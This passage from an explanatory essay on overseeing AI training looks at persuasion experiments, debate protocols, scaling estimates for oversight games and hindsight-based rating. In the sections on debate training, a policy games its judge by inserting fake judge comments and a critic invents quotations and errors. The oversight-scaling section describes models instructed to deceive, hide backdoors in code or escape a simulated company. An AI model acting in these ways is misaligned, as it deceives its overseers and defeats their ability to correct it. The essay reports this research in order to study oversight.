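| Exploit becomes harder to find by a factor of | Capacity doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
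|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 16 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1,000 | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1,000,000 | 60 months | 120 months | 239 months |

Making an exploit a million times harder to find delays its discovery only twice as long as making it a thousand times harder. If two defences work independently, their factors multiply and their delays add. If exploits that get past one usually get past the other, the second defence adds much less delay. Nobody appears to have measured F or T for exploits of human raters, so the formula can't yet predict a date.

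The formula also assumes that a policy finds exploits by trial and error. A policy that understood its raters well might instead work out what would convince them and write it at the first attempt. Making exploits rarer among random drafts would not delay such a policy.

The third premise is false for some defences. More computing power doesn't weaken a cap on selection, because the developer chooses how many drafts compete. A more capable base model could weaken it by writing persuasive falsehoods more often. If the fictitious guideline appeared in one in 100 drafts instead of one in 10,000, best-of-16 would select it 15% of the time instead of 0.16%. A list of permitted answers doesn't weaken as models improve, provided every answer on it is harmless, but it rules out most of what people want from a chatbot. The third premise is plausible for style limits, rubrics and pools of raters, but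 it remains a conjecture.

### How persuasive are current models?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 100-point scale. They then exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

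The researchers recruited strong human competitors and paid them to win. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed opinions more than any group of people did:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
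| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made about 50% more claims per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

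In the fourth experiment, the AI and a group of professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to depend on speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. This supports limiting how much a policy can write, which a developer can do. But even under these limits, the AI changed opinions by nearly ten points.

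Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These results support the second premise as far as current persuasiveness goes, but they don't show how quickly models are improving. They also cover only text conversations between strangers, and the researchers note that salespeople, negotiators or people the audience already trusts might do better than their human persuaders did.

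### When the rater can check

A model that is more persuasive than a champion debater can still fail to convince a rater that a wrong answer is right. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, but just over half still did not. They were also giving opinions rather than looking for mistakes, as in the earlier persuasion experiments.

A rater judging the lisinopril answer can look up the dose for patients with weak kidneys on the drug's official label, which gives the same dose however well the policy argues. To mislead her about the dose, the policy has to persuade her not to look, or to look for the wrong thing.

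Models can sometimes persuade raters to accept wrong answers even when the raters can check the source, as Wen and colleagues' raters often did with the passage in front of them. Background knowledge doesn't fully protect people either. In the experiments on British policy, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

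Evidence helps a rater most when a single source settles the question, and less when the rater has to decide whether a research plan is sound or a large program contains a subtle flaw, because a proper check could take days. For such tasks, researchers have proposed having another AI help the rater.

### Giving the model an opponent

Human weaknesses may be fixed for raters working alone but not for raters with AI help. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. If one model misleads the judge, its opponent can win by exposing it, and the opponent improves as models do.

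Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with the QuALITY reading questions. The judges could not read the story. The debaters could, and a tool marked which of their quotations really came from it. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges chose between two answers, with these results:

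| Help given to the judge | Human judges correct | Judge models correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. This lowered a judge model's accuracy when it heard only one adviser, but raised accuracy in debates, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. This is encouraging, but the result depended on judges being able to trust the marked quotations. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and they were not trained to win debates.

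Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train models this way. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a judge model provides the reward. A policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to solve difficult math problems and to criticize its own solutions in the role of an opponent. A weaker judge model read both the solution and the criticism and decided whether the answer was right. The researchers never updated the judge, so its weaknesses stayed fixed while the policy kept improving, as in the pessimistic argument.

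Without the critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A policy rewarded for actually correct answers reached 77.3%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training will usually teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

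With a weaker version of the judge, which could not reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the policy reply to the criticism restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. However, both sides resorted to bold type, capital letters and accusations, so the debate did not become more honest even though accuracy improved.

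Instructions had little effect on the critic's behaviour. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the judge rejected a solution, and over training it stopped confirming them. In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict on each solution, which it learned to do only slowly.

The experiment shows that help from an AI can keep a fixed judge useful for longer, but not whether debate stops exploitation or only delays it. No people took part, and the gap in ability was small, since the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it harder to separate good arguments from persuasive ones in subjects without clear answers.

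### What happens as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight would fare with a larger gap. They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which uses a scale like the one for chess players. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger side should win about 91% of the time. They then had models of different strengths play four games, in which a guard tries to stop an opponent that has instructions to deceive or escape. From the results, they estimated how often the guard would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger:

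| Game | What the guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debates hardly helped at this gap. Debate seems to do much better than the others largely because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

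These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage against an equally able opponent. The rating formula gives it a 50% chance against an opponent 400 points more able. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With ten stages, all succeed about 31% of the time. If the guard has no initial advantage, even two stages are worse than one, with a 6% chance of success instead of 9%.

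Some trends were more hopeful. In debates on one set of questions, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, and more capable judges chose the right answer more often. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their malicious programs worked, not because the programs were harder to detect.

These estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues fitted simple lines to the results and assumed that the trends would continue. They told the models to deceive but did not train them to. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect style, as earlier comparisons of Llama 4 Maverick suggested. All the guards were models, so nobody knows where a human rater with good tools would fall on this scale. The study supports the idea that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, but it can't be used to predict when the gap will be too large for people to oversee models.

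### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate has a weakness that doesn't depend on the judge. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many difficult parts that an honest opponent knows one of them is wrong but can't tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and notes that it arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

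When a very large number is the product of two secret primes, a computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. He splits the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. His opponent knows this is false, but she has to pick a range to challenge, and she will probably pick one without a factor. The debater can then split that range again, and she loses even though both of them know she is right.

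Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the opponent's task. A *prover* breaks the claim into parts, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then has to choose a part whose probability is wrong and label that probability too high or too low. The prover earns reward in proportion to the estimator's error, and loses reward if it gets the direction wrong.

Suppose one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator says exactly one is false and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true part, so the estimator will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that part into ten and hides the flaw again, the estimator can limit the error to about one point. The prover therefore no longer gains much by hiding the flaw, even if the estimator can't find it.

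The team proves that an estimator can match any dishonest prover on average without vastly more computing power than he has. But the computing power she needs grows steeply with the number of parts each claim is split into. By the theorem's formula, splitting a claim into ten parts instead of two multiplies her work by about 80 million, so practical versions would need to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

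The method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if small doubts about the parts of its argument cause only small doubts about the conclusion. The team's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. If each study has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority verdict is wrong is at most 8%. But if an argument needs all 100 of its steps to be right, and each step is wrong 1% of the time, the whole argument could be wrong every time, because a different step could fail on each occasion. Many mathematical proofs and computer programs have this structure, although a prover may be able to find a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

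Prover-estimator debate is so far a theoretical result. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed. The proof also assumes that humans judge the smallest questions correctly. If a short message can mislead a person, the protocol fails at that point. Security amplification has the same weakness. Prover-estimator debate therefore addresses arguments that are too complex to check, but not raters who make mistakes on simple questions.

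### Judging by what happens later

Another approach is to ask raters about an answer's consequences instead of the answer itself. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice may have influenced that prediction. A confident answer about lisinopril earns approval partly because it makes the patient expect a good result.

*RLHS* removes this influence by simulating the outcome before asking for a rating. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a separate model determines how the purchase turns out. That model doesn't see the conversation, so a false promise can still affect what the customer buys but not what they find out afterwards.

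The true utility scores show why this discourages false promises. A customer who buys a television without a feature they needed scores −1, and one who buys nothing scores 0. A customer who pays £800 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost £600 scores 0.75. If a customer needs 8K resolution and no television in the shop has it, an honest answer leaves them with 0, while a false claim may leave them with −1.

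The team found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses as in the marketplace task. In an online study with people, the models trained on hindsight also led to better choices and higher satisfaction. However, a larger language model playing the customer gave the training ratings, so the human results show that the finished models were better but don't show whether human raters would have produced the same improvement.

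The policy could also exploit the simulator. RLHS argues that the simulator's mistakes don't harm the training incentive because they don't depend on what the policy says. But the policy can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will go well. If the simulator doesn't account for possible lisinopril buildup in patients with weak kidneys, it will predict that the standard dose works, and training will reward the dangerous answer.

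Real outcomes avoid this problem, and waiting for them may also weaken persuasion. When researchers who had tested AI against debaters contacted their participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rater who returns to an answer months later might also be less impressed by how it sounded, though nobody has tested this. But waiting ten months for each round of ratings would make training very slow, and if an answer recommended a dangerous dose, the rating would be corrected only after the dose had caused the harm that the rating should have prevented.
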